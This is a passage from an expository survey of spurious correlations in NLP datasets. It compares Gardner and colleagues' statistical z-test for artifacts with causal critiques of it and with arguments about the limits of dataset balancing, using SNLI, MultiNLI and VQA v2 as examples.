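With three labels, the formula becomes 1 / (3 − 2r) if the collector discards examples with each of the other two labels at the same rate r. Serrano and colleagues counted 2,381 SNLI training examples containing "nobody", of which 2,368 are labeled "contradiction" and 13 have another label. To produce that ratio, the imaginary collector would have to discard 99.7% of the "nobody" examples with other labels.

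### A test for each word

Even an unbiased collector won't get an exactly even split, so a test has to allow for chance. If a word occurs n times and the occurrences are independent, the observed share p̂ varies around the true share p with variance p(1 − p)/n. (Gardner and colleagues print this variance with an extra square, but the test itself uses the standard form.) The test assumes that r is zero, so that the true share is p₀ = 0.5, and computes

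z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

The z-statistic is the number of standard deviations by which the observed share exceeds an even split. SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, and a test that is wrong 1% of the time would flag about 280 of them by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of tests. A word then needs a z of about 4.96 to be flagged.

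For the collector with r = 0.1, the expected share exceeds one half by 0.026, and the expected z is about 0.053 × √n, which reaches 4.96 when the word has occurred roughly 8,900 times. At that count, the test has only about a 50% chance of detecting the bias, because about half of all samples fall below the expected share. A 90% chance requires about 14,000 occurrences. The table gives this collector's figures at four sample sizes.

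| Occurrences of the word | Expected share with the favoured label | Share needed to pass the test | Chance of detecting the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.526 | 0.748 | almost none |
| 1,000 | 0.526 | 0.578 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.526 | 0.525 | about 62% |
| 100,000 | 0.526 | 0.508 | almost certain |

### Whether larger datasets have more artifacts

Gardner and colleagues conclude from this analysis that realistic datasets depart further from competency problems as they grow. The table supports a weaker claim. The expected share is the same in every row because the formula 1 / (2 − r) does not contain n. Chance variation shrinks as n grows. With 100 occurrences, any share between 0.43 and 0.62 would be unremarkable, so the observed split is often further from even in a small dataset than in a large one.

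A larger dataset gives more power to detect the bias. Gardner and colleagues count a feature as an artifact only if its share differs significantly from an even split, so a larger dataset will have more artifacts even if the collectors are no more biased. They report that a random sample of 24% of SNLI has many fewer artifacts than the whole corpus and take this as confirmation, but the sample came from the same workers and has the same underlying bias. Cutting the data to 24% roughly halves every z-score, so a word that scores 9 on the full corpus scores about 4.4 and no longer counts as an artifact.

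The analysis does show that more data from the same process won't remove the bias. A larger sample reduces random variation, but the share converges to 0.526, not 0.5. The extra data can also help a model exploit the bias. For an auditor or a model, 100 occurrences are too few to distinguish a true share of 0.526 from noise, but 100,000 are enough to estimate it closely. Using the bias then improves the model's score on a test set from the same distribution, since a guess based on the word alone is right 52.6% of the time there and 50% of the time on balanced data.

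In practice, the collection process may change as a dataset grows. Gardner and colleagues consider a project that recruits more writers, each with their own biases. If these biases are unrelated, they tend to cancel out, and the larger dataset should be closer to a competency problem. But it will still contain biases that the writers share, such as those from the instructions or from ordinary word usage.

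### Common words with small biases

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI with p₀ set to one third. The familiar words, such as "nobody", "sleeping", "cat" and "outdoors", were well above the threshold, and so were very many other words. The two highest-scoring words for neutral were "for" and "to". The highest-scoring word for entailment was "there", and "near" was fifth.

Earlier studies, including one by Gururangan and colleagues, ranked words by pointwise mutual information. This measure divides the label's share among examples with the word by its share in the whole dataset, then takes the logarithm. The three labels are about equally common in SNLI, so the ranking depends only on the label's share among examples with the word. A word that occurs once has a share of 100% and ranks at the top, so researchers who use this measure also set a more or less arbitrary minimum frequency.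 The z-test doesn't need one, because the share it requires depends on how often the word occurs. That share is about 57% for a word with 100 occurrences, 41% for a word with 1,000 and 36% for a word with 10,000. The test can therefore detect common words that are only mildly associated with one label, which a fixed cutoff on the share would miss.

The association of "for" and "to" with the neutral label looks like a real discovery, because workers often made a caption neutral by adding a purpose. The association is much stronger in machine-written text. In the hypotheses that Proebsting and Poliak collected from GPT-4, 89% of the 5,791 uses of "for" and 85% of the 7,087 uses of "to" were in neutral examples. In the human-written hypotheses they used for comparison, neither word reached 80% for any label.

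Other researchers keep such words off their lists. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* ranks pairs of adjacent words by a measure that takes the logarithm of their frequency, so that very common pairs don't dominate the ranking. Without the logarithm, only one explicit negation, "nobody is", made the top 15 for contradiction. Serrano and colleagues chose words by their z-scores but left out function words such as "to", arguing that they score highly simply because they occur often.

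The disagreement arises because z combines the strength of a correlation with the amount of evidence for it. From the counts above, "nobody" has a z of about 68. A word with a share of only 40% would have the same z if it occurred about 234,000 times. "Nobody" almost determines the label, whereas the common word improves a guess from 33% to 40%. Judging how much a correlation matters therefore requires the share as well as the z. Among words with at least 100 occurrences, Serrano and colleagues found that a word's share for a label differed from an even split by an average of 5.7 percentage points in SNLI and 2.2 in MultiNLI.

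Linguists had argued about the same problem years earlier. Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, took 820 long texts from the British National Corpus, divided them randomly into two halves, and tested whether each word was equally frequent in both. The halves differed only by chance, yet most of the common words failed the test. The average error term for the ten most common words was 18.8, compared with the 0.5 expected if words were chosen at random. Kilgarriff argues that nobody chooses words at random, so a hypothesis of randomness is always false and enough text will always refute it. Gries (2010), in *Help in Applying Appropriate Statistical Test and Its Interpretation*, a message to a mailing list, replied that such tests sometimes work as they should once researchers correct for the number of tests.

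Gardner and colleagues make that correction, but it doesn't account for occurrences that depend on one another. Kilgarriff assigned whole texts to the two halves, and a word that appears once in a text is likely to appear there again. SNLI has a similar problem, since one worker's favourite phrase can account for many of a word's occurrences. Gardner and colleagues also counted a word twice if it appeared twice in an example. The uncertainty is therefore larger than the formula gives. This hardly matters for "nobody", but some words just above the threshold may fall below it once the dependence is taken into account.

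Comparing z-scores before and after a change to a dataset can also mislead. *FinNLI* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) used the language model Llama 3.1 to write hypotheses about sentences from company reports and earnings calls. "May" had the highest z-score of any feature, 94.7 for the neutral label. After the researchers filtered out examples with strongly skewed features, the z-score for "might" fell from 56.8 to 25.8. Some of that fall could reflect the smaller dataset, since removing four fifths of the examples with "might" without changing their label proportions would have lowered the z-score by about the same amount.

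In at least one FinNLI example, the model that wrote the hypothesis, either Llama or GPT-4, wrongly labeled a sentence containing "might" as neutral. The premise was that an interruption in supplies "could" hurt the company's results, and the model had changed "could" to "might". The finance experts who checked the example changed the label to entailment.

### Whether models use the weak correlations

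A correlation in a dataset is harmful only if models pick it up. To test whether they do, Gardner and colleagues used two language models already trained by other researchers, ALBERT on SNLI and RoBERTa on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset. They assigned each word that occurred at least 20 times to the label for which it had the highest z, then took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest for each label. They gave each model one word at a time, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probability it gave to the label.

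For the SNLI model, the high-scoring words raised that probability more than the low-scoring words did, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. For the RTE model, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues suggest that the difference is smaller for RTE because it has about a hundredth as much data. That is plausible, but the two experiments also used different models and collections of text.

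They point out that a one-word input is very unnatural. They chose it because swapping high-scoring words for low-scoring ones in real sentences would mostly produce nonsense, and they accept that a model may treat a word differently in context. A model that had learned the frequencies in SNLI should lean toward neutral when given only "for", just as a person who knew the corpus would, but that leaning might not affect its prediction once it had two full sentences to compare. The averages also combine strong clues with weak ones. The 50 top words for contradiction almost certainly include "nobody", so the 12.5 points don't show how much a model relies on words only weakly associated with a label.

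Serrano and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary test examples. They selected the 50 words most strongly linked to each label and divided the examples containing these words into those with the usual label and those with an unusual one. A model that had not learned the correlations should be equally accurate on both groups. The researchers trained a larger version of RoBERTa three times on each of three datasets. On SNLI and on a set of duplicate questions, the model was more accurate on examples with the usual label, and the probability of a difference that large arising by chance was below 10<sup>−16</sup> in every run. On the third dataset, QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, the evidence was weak, with probabilities between 0.006 and 0.053.

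This method uses real sentences, but the examples with unusual labels may be harder for other reasons. Serrano and colleagues cite the word "favorite". A photo caption rarely establishes what anyone's favorite thing is, so a hypothesis with that word is nearly always neutral, and the few with another label may be poor examples.

Editing the examples avoids some of these difficulties. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose patterns that might predict the label, each written as short code that checks a text for it. They kept patterns whose correlation with a label was statistically significant and above a minimum size, and that met both criteria again on held-out data. GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checked the result. Ravuru and Srivastava concluded that the classifier had been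 using the pattern if its probability for the associated label fell by a statistically significant amount that averaged more than three percentage points.

Ten patterns from MultiNLI reached this stage. BERT used nine of them. RoBERTa used six of those nine, and the three it didn't use were all linked to contradiction. Neither model used the tenth pattern, in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no". Its odds ratio was 10.01, meaning that the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high with the pattern as without it. The strength of a correlation in the data is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular model uses it. The edits can also change other things in the sentence, and in a check of 100 accepted edits, six had altered the correct label.

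Ravuru and Srivastava also tested words that express sentiment in two sets of film reviews. The words were strongly linked to the labels, with average odds ratios of about 5, but none of the 13 they could test passed. They expected this, since in their view such words correlate with the label because they are what the task measures. Gardner and colleagues take the opposite view of "amazing". The experiment can't settle which view is right, because the edits had to preserve the sentiment of the review. A rewrite that removed "amazing" would need to leave or supply other signs of praise, so a classifier that merely counted positive words could give the same answer before and after. The result, from one model trained once on each dataset, shows that the classifier didn't depend on one particular word.

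### What counts as a simple feature

The rule forbids correlations with simple features but doesn't define "simple". Gardner and colleagues admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. They think single words are an uncontroversial place to start and that researchers may also want to control for more complex features. The definition has to exclude some functions of the input. The correct answer is itself a function of the whole input, so if every function counted as a feature, no task could meet the condition.

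Later work has greatly widened what counts as a simple feature. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) applies the same z-statistic to single words, pairs of adjacent words, the length of the hypothesis, its length relative to the premise, the share of words the two sentences have in common, and the prediction of a BERT model given only the hypothesis. That prediction comes from a neural network with about a hundred million parameters, and it is simple only in that it doesn't use the premise.

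How a program computes a feature also affects the result. The ten highest-scoring features that Magomere and colleagues found in Llama's hypotheses include "flu" and "actors", which have little to do with company reports. The list also includes "influence" and "factors", which contain those strings, so the program was evidently matching parts of words.

A dataset can also show little bias in single words and still contain serious artifacts. In MultiNLI the average word is only 2.2 points away from an even split, yet BERT learned from it to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. Checking single words can't detect that pattern, because it depends on comparing the two sentences.

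Weak clues can also add up. Suppose a text contains 20 words that all favour the same label, each with the bias of the collector with r = 0.1. Each word multiplies the odds of that label by 1/0.9. If the words are independent within each label, together they raise its probability from 50% to 89%. If each word occurred only 1,000 times in the dataset, the test would almost certainly miss all of them.

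Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, criticise the test for examining only one feature at a time. They trained simple classifiers on the words and word pairs in 19 benchmarks used for large language models. The classifiers predicted the answers well above chance on some benchmarks but no better than chance on others. Testing combinations of words finds more artifacts, but it also makes it harder to maintain that every correlation is an artifact, since a combination such as "not amazing" is much closer to the meaning of a sentence than either word alone. Balancing single words may even strengthen the correlations between combinations and labels, as Serrano and colleagues found for word pairs when they gave more weight to examples with unusual labels.

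Gardner and colleagues met this difficulty in their second analysis, which examined sentences where a phrase could attach to a verb or a noun. In "We ate spaghetti with forks" the phrase "with forks" describes the eating, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" the phrase "with meatballs" describes the spaghetti. They treated each pair of verb and preposition as one feature and found many pairs near or above the threshold for significance. One of the most skewed was "have" with "of", where the phrase almost always attaches to the noun. They did not count it as an artifact, because English grammar allows "of" to attach to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic constructions.

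The exception is sensible, but applying it requires knowing why the pair predicts the answer, which can't be determined from a z-score. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes whether a feature predicts the label from the causal question of whether changing the feature would change the label.

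## The view that only causal knowledge separates faults from facts

Suppose a dataset's reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive labels in sentences such as "The pizza was amazing". Under Gardner and colleagues' rule, both correlations are artifacts. Eisenstein points out two differences between them. Some group of diners may well dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine reviewers using "amazing" to express disapproval. And replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Neither difference would show up in the label counts, which could be identical for the two words. On this view, a person has to know how changing the word would affect the label before calling a correlation a fault.

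### Seeing a word and changing it

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves everything else to follow its usual course. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. Tidal range correlates with the brightness of the night because both depend on the phase of the moon, but holding back the tide would not make the night darker. Statisticians call a correlation spurious if there is no causal link between the variables, even if it is stable enough to be useful for prediction, as this one is.

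The corresponding property for a label is counterfactual invariance. A label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing only that feature in any example would not change the label.

Eisenstein explains the idea with a toy grammar that generates restaurant reviews. Each sentence names a food (pizza or sushi), continues with "was" or "wasn't", and ends with an adjective. The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective. The grammar first picks a food and a sentiment together, with probabilities set by a parameter α between −1 and 1. Positive pizza sentences and negative sushi sentences each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4.

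With α = 0.6, 100 typical sentences include 40 that praise pizza, 10 that criticise it, 10 that praise sushi and 40 that criticise it. Pizza sentences are 80% positive and sushi sentences are 20% positive. Suppose an editor changes the food to sushi in all 100 sentences. "The pizza was great" becomes "The sushi was great", which is still praise, so 50 of the 100 sentences remain positive. In the notation of causal theory, P(positive | sushi) is 0.2, but P(positive | do(sushi)) is 0.5, the same as P(positive | do(pizza)).

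A model that predicts from the food alone is right 80% of the time on these data. In a town that prefers sushi, where α might be −0.6, it would be right 20% of the time. Eisenstein wants researchers to remove this kind of pattern.

### The adjective and the negation

Two more parameters, β₊ and β₋, determine how often people use negation. A positive sentence reads "was great" with probability β₊ and "wasn't disappointing" otherwise. A negative sentence reads "was disappointing" with probability β₋ and "wasn't great" otherwise. Half of all sentences are positive, so among sentences with "great", the positive share is β₊ / (β₊ + 1 − β₋), and among sentences with "wasn't", it is (1 − β₊) / (2 − β₊ − β₋).

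| β₊ | β₋ | Positive among sentences with "great" (%) | Positive among sentences with "wasn't" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 76 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |

In the first row, people seldom use negation, whether they are praising or complaining, so only the adjective predicts the label. In the second, they sometimes soften a complaint to "wasn't great", and both words predict the label. In the third, they nearly always complain this way, and only the negation predicts the label. None of these habits is a bias in any ordinary sense. Eisenstein therefore thinks Gardner and colleagues attribute such correlations too narrowly to the biases of annotators and the examples they were shown.

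The last row meets the competency condition for both words, but changing "was" to "wasn't" reverses the sentiment of every sentence, and so does swapping the adjective.

A word can therefore correlate with the label without affecting it, as "pizza" does, or affect the label without correlating with it, as both words in the last row do. A spurious correlation in the causal sense requires a departure from the competency condition, meaning that the feature predicts the label, but it also requires that changing the feature does not change the label. Eisenstein recommends focusing data cleaning on features that meet both requirements.

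He also argues that full compliance with the competency condition is extremely rare. The toy grammar complies only if α is exactly 0 and β₊ and β₋ are both exactly one half. A larger grammar has more such parameters, each adding a constraint. If almost every word in a natural dataset violates the condition, a violation alone does little to help a researcher decide which words to worry about.

### What the toy leaves unsolved

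Concern about inference datasets arose partly because words such as "not" predict contradiction. Many researchers would rather have a model learn sentiment from "great" than from "wasn't", since the negation only reverses what the adjective expresses. Neither criterion supports that preference. Changing either word changes the label, and although a dataset builder can make the negation uninformative by setting β₊ equal to β₋, they could just as easily make the adjective uninformative by setting β₊ equal to 1 − β₋. Eisenstein suggests that the preference might be justified by considering many tasks together and favoring features that each directly affect only a few labels, but he doesn't develop the idea.

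The toy example also works because its causal structure is known. Nobody is likely to write a complete causal model of every possible English sentence. Eisenstein proposes using partial models, which state a few invariances that people are confident about. For instance, the sentiment of a film review should not change when the actors' names change, even if some actors mostly appear in good films. Stating each invariance requires knowledge of the task, and Eisenstein's central claim is that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without such knowledge.

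### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) divides the suspect features into two kinds using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in an example with both the feature and the label, the label would change if something else replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, in an example with neither, adding the feature would produce the label.

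In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name has a low value on both measures, so a model should ignore it. In natural language inference, however, a model has to use negation together with the rest of the sentence. If the premise is that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time", the hypothesis that it "will not grow" is a contradiction, but no one could tell this with "not" blanked out. The word is necessary there, although adding "not" to other hypotheses often doesn't produce a contradiction.

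Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that this may make every feature in language spurious, since context can change the effect of any word. Their definition is therefore close to Gardner and colleagues' rule, but it leads to different advice about necessary features.

To test that advice, they compared two features in MultiNLI. One was an irrelevant mark, "!!", which they added to the end of a quarter of the hypotheses, 90% of them neutral. The other was the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise, which they classify as necessary. They gradually removed information about each feature from RoBERTa's internal representations. Removing the mark had little effect on accuracy, but removing word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on pairs with high overlap and no entailment, which are the cases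 such a correction is supposed to help.

Necessary features are also harder to test. A researcher can replace "Spielberg" with another director and check that the prediction stays the same. But replacing "not" should often change the prediction, so the researcher has to keep the word and alter the rest of the sentence, which introduces new difficulties. RoBERTa was right on 56.2% of the HANS pairs with complete word overlap and no entailment, but on 93.6% of the high-overlap pairs without entailment in MultiNLI itself. The HANS pairs require understanding constructions such as the passive, which are rare in MultiNLI pairs of this type, so some of the errors on HANS may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than a rule about shared words.

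The two probabilities don't solve Eisenstein's problem with negation. In his three-part sentences, swapping either "was" for "wasn't" or one adjective for the other always reverses the label, so both probabilities equal 1 for both features. Estimating the probabilities for real text also takes a lot of human work, because a person has to read the edited examples and decide whether the label has changed.

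### Training a model to ignore a feature

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to a property Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the text that would have existed if Z had been z. A simple check is to change "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and compare the predictions. For a property such as the sentiment of a whole review, a program can't easily produce the altered text, so Veitch and colleagues looked for signs of invariance in ordinary data.

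The sign of an invariant model depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so the text is a cause of the votes. If sentiment and votes also share a common cause, such as the type of product, an invariant model's predictions should be independent of sentiment across all reviews. With star ratings, the label causes the text, because the reviewer writes to explain an opinion they already hold. In that case, the predictions should be independent of Z among reviews with the same rating.

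Veitch and colleagues turned each condition into a training penalty and tested both penalties on Amazon clothing reviews, labelled by rating. They tied the rating to a meaningless marker by rewriting "the" and "a" in some reviews, for example as "thexxxxx". Switching the marker changed as few as 1.4% of predictions under the penalty that matched the causal direction, and at least 2.8% under the other. In a second experiment, Z was the review's real sentiment and the label was a product category. There, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to sentiment than using no penalty did. An engineer therefore needs causal knowledge to choose the remedy as well as to identify the fault.

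These signs are necessary for invariance, but Fawkes and Evans (2023) show in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that the signs do not guarantee it. Suppose an outcome is "yes" half the time whatever the value of Z. Z may have no effect on anyone, or changing Z may reverse the outcome in every case, turning half from yes to no and half from no to yes. The two situations produce identical data, much as in the last row of the table. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence tests puts any lower limit on how often invariance holds. They also prove that, for nearly all causal models with discrete variables, if Z influences every part of the input, the only invariant predictors are those that give the same answer for every input.

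Veitch and colleagues ran into that extreme when they applied their penalty to negation words in MultiNLI. The penalty greatly improved accuracy on the hardest combination of label and negation and slightly reduced overall accuracy, but when they made it too strong, the model gave the same answer to every pair. Joshi and colleagues argue that full invariance is the wrong goal for such words, because changing them can change the correct label.

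### The causal test applied to language models

Researchers now test large language models by editing one attribute in a prompt and checking whether the answer changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that when the answer changes, the attribute often has little to do with it. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they left the gender unchanged and paraphrased one sentence in each question, it changed its answer to 14.1%.

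The toy grammar lets an editor change the food and nothing else. In real text, editing a patient's gender also changes which words appear and how common they are, so the measured effect may come from gender, wording or both. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each edit with paraphrases that change about the same share of the text. They applied this method to an earlier study of 100 patient descriptions, which had reported that models were sensitive to gender and style. Only 5 of 120 tests found a significant difference between an edit and the paraphrases. All 5 involved more expressive language and the smaller of two Llama models, and none involved gender.

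The method can detect real effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers. On biographies of professors and nurses, making the subject female reduced the odds that Qwen3-32B assigned to "professor" by about 40%, though this rarely changed its final answer. In the medical tests, the effects of gender were indistinguishable from those of rewording, but with only 100 patient descriptions, the tests could have missed modest effects. A paraphrase that accidentally alters the meaning also makes the comparison too strict. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) reports a related problem in models that process images and text, where features unrelated to gender distort the bias scores. It recommends measuring how much the scores move when those features change.

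In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) extended the test to open-ended answers. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. Following a policy developed with domain experts, they labelled each pair "invariant" if both prompts should get the same answer, "dependent" if the answer requires the demographic information, and "agnostic" if either treatment is acceptable. They then trained a small Qwen model with reinforcement learning, using a second model, the reward model, to score its answers.

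Ordinary training made the answers better overall but increased the differences within invariant pairs. The reward model was partly responsible because it gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. The most successful remedy was to score all the answers to both prompts under the same prompt, swapping demographic words where necessary, so that only differences between the answers affected the scores. This slowed the growth of the differences but did not stop it.

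One of the measures was DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people. Yang and colleagues tested two Llama models and found that none of its 14 demographic contrasts had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing, so part of the increase on that measure could reflect a general sensitivity to wording. Three other language models scored the open-ended answers, and those scores also worsened under ordinary training. The whole experiment depends on labels that Demir and colleagues describe as contestable judgments about when demographic information should matter.

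### Benchmarks that disagree about the remedies

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that benchmarks for methods of dealing with spurious correlations often rank the methods differently, which suggests that researchers don't all mean the same thing by the term. These benchmarks divide the test examples into groups, such as water birds photographed on land, and score a method by its accuracy on the group where it does worst. Of 22 methods, the best on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

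Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark of spurious correlations. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks of similar difficulty should rank the methods similarly. They measure difficulty by training one model normally and another with extra weight on the small groups, then comparing how much probability each gives to the correct labels in the worst group. A high value means the correlation is a large part of what makes the task hard. Waterbirds scores 1.32 and NICO++ scores −0.47, so the two seem to measure different things.

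ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on image backgrounds, failed all three requirements. MultiNLI failed only the third, which Bell and colleagues take as a criticism of its use for this purpose, since its creators designed it for something else. They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark closest in difficulty to one's own data. On most datasets in their trial, this did at least as well as choosing by the average over all the benchmarks, but the gains were at most about two percentage points.

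The benchmarks may also overstate how well the methods work. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) argues that common test conditions make the methods too easy to tune. It compares the methods when data is scarce and a strong correlation also appears in the examples used for tuning, as it would for someone who didn't know about the fault.

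### What the statistical side can reply

Defenders of the competency condition can answer that auditors seldom have a causal model. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12, or 4%, used a causal definition. Papers far more often judged a correlation by whether it holds on new data (44%), is relevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%) or would be used by a person (18%). Researchers cannot intervene on a fixed dataset, and inferring causes from observations alone is very difficult. Auditors can run the z-test of Gardner and colleagues without a causal model, because it requires only the words and the labels.

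Eisenstein's own result supports using that test as a first step. If every correlation that is spurious in the causal sense also departs from the competency condition, a list of departures will include the single-word faults, provided the dataset is large enough to reveal them. People or edited examples can then show which departures matter. Ravuru and Srivastava work in this order, using correlations to find candidate patterns and then rewritten texts to check them.

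Gardner's side can also appeal to the purpose of a benchmark. In the first row of the table, "great" has a real effect on the label, so the causal criterion doesn't count its correlation as spurious. Yet a model that reads only the adjective scores 90% without handling negation. Eisenstein accepts that a model that relies on negation being rare is not competent. Joshi and colleagues would locate the fault in the model, which ignores a second necessary feature. But the 90% score is more useful than the causal status of "great" for judging whether the benchmark tests negation.

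Once the statistical test flags a word, however, someone still has to know the language well enough to judge it, as Gardner and colleagues did with "have" and "of".

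## The view that balancing data cannot succeed and can remove knowledge

Gardner et al. and Eisenstein disagree about which correlations are faults, but both want researchers to remove the faulty ones from their data. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that this can work for training sets. Balancing means adding, editing or removing examples so that chosen features no longer predict the label. They argue that a little balancing leaves many spurious correlations in place, while thorough balancing leaves the model nothing to learn. They also think some of these correlations are knowledge a model should have.

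### An arms race between datasets and models

By 2022, builders of language datasets had been balancing them for several years. Some added examples, as in VQA v2, which pairs each question with two photographs that call for different answers, so the answer is harder to guess from the question alone. Others used adversarial filtering, which removes or replaces examples that a helper model solves easily. Developers then trained larger models, which usually solved a new dataset within a year or two, and the next builders filtered more aggressively. Schwartz and Stanovsky call this an arms race and list the scores for six datasets.

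| Dataset | Task | First baseline | Best score by 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | Choosing what happens next | 59% | 86% |
| HellaSwag | The same, with harder wrong answers | 47% | 93% |
| WinoGrande | Deciding which of two nouns fits a blank | 79% | 90% |
| αNLI | Choosing the better explanation of an event | 69% | 92% |
| ReCoRD | Filling in a missing name after reading an article | 47% | 94% |
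| DROP | Answering questions that need counting or arithmetic | 47 (F1) | 88 (F1) |

They take these gains as a sign that larger models had learned subtler correlations, and they cite earlier work in which larger models relied more on such correlations. The scores alone don't establish this, because a model that had learned more about everyday events from its pretraining text would also have improved.

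Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument about where the race leads doesn't depend on how the models got their scores. If builders keep filtering with stronger helper models, the only examples left will be those in which even the strongest helper finds no pattern. The dataset will then be fully balanced, and they use two toy examples to show why that is undesirable.

### Four phrases and a two-word shortcut

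In the first toy example, the training set has four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition.

A model can get all four phrases right by learning that "not" reverses the adjective or by memorising four two-word patterns. A model that has memorised the patterns will match "very good" in the new phrase "not very good" and wrongly answer "positive". If the input is just "good", no pattern matches and the model has to guess.

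A model could also fit the training set by keeping the adjective's meaning when "very" is present and reversing it otherwise, because "very" and "not" never occur together there. That rule gets both new phrases wrong. Balancing the single words therefore leaves at least three rules with perfect training scores, and only one of them matches how English works.

A builder could break the two-word pattern by adding "not very good" as a negative example, but a model could then memorise three-word patterns. The number of patterns to balance also grows quickly with their length. SNLI's vocabulary allows about 392 million pairs of words, nearly 700 for every example in the corpus, so most pairs that occur are too rare for anyone to measure their balance.

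Schwartz and Stanovsky go further. Sarcasm can reverse the meaning of a text of any length, so they count even a complete process of reasoning as spurious if it misses sarcasm. If every rule that sometimes fails is spurious, only a model that reads perfectly is free of spurious rules, and no dataset could guarantee such a model. This makes their conclusion hard to dispute, but a weaker objection to Gardner and colleagues, who ask only that simple features carry no information about the label. Gardner and colleagues don't specify exactly which features count as simple, however.

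The two-feature problem also occurs in practice, in VQA v2. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched its training set for combinations of question words and visible objects that predict an answer. They found about 1.12 million rules, and about 90% of them combined words with objects. Pairing the questions had not controlled for these combinations. For example, if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket, "tennis" is right 98% of the time. But "tennis" is wrong when the question is about the sports field in the background, which is for soccer.

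The count overstates the problem, because many rules overlap and a rule needed only about eight matching examples and 30% accuracy to qualify. The models' errors are better evidence. One rule answers "skateboarding" when the question contains "this", "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a skateboard. It matched 31 validation examples and was wrong on four. Two leading models gave the rule's answer on all 31, so they made the same four errors.

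On the 63,298 validation examples where every matching rule was wrong, one of these models scored 33.9%, compared with 63.5% overall. Those examples may also be harder for other reasons. Seven methods meant to reduce reliance on such patterns raised the 33.9% score by at most half a percentage point.

### Balancing until nothing is left

The second toy example uses the exclusive-or rule again, with a label of 1 if two bits differ.

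| First bit | Second bit | Original label | Label of the added example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The original four examples are balanced for single bits, but a model can still learn the rule from the two bits together. To balance the pairs as well, a builder has to add each input again with the opposite label. Each input then appears equally often with each label, and no model can do better than guessing. Likewise, if the longest document in a text dataset has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words also balances every whole document, so a model can learn nothing about the labels from the text.

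The example shows that complete balancing makes the task unlearnable, but a builder can stop earlier. With three bits, for instance, the label could be 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Whatever values any two bits have, the third decides the label, so all single bits and all pairs are balanced and the rule is still learnable. In real text, a builder can balance "not good" without mislabeling it, because longer contexts such as "not good, but superb" contain the same pair of words with a positive label.

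Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether any level of balancing can remove all spurious correlations and still leave enough for a model to learn from, and whether an algorithm could find that level. They concede that balancing removes some spurious correlations, which can help a model generalise, and that filtered training sets are more efficient to use.

Experiments support the concession. Wu and colleagues had a language model write new inference examples and discarded those that strengthened the most biased features, including word pairs and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model. The filter rejected about 85% of the examples from a generator trained on SNLI in the ordinary way, so they trained the generator to avoid biased wording. They then filtered SNLI itself and combined it with the new examples.

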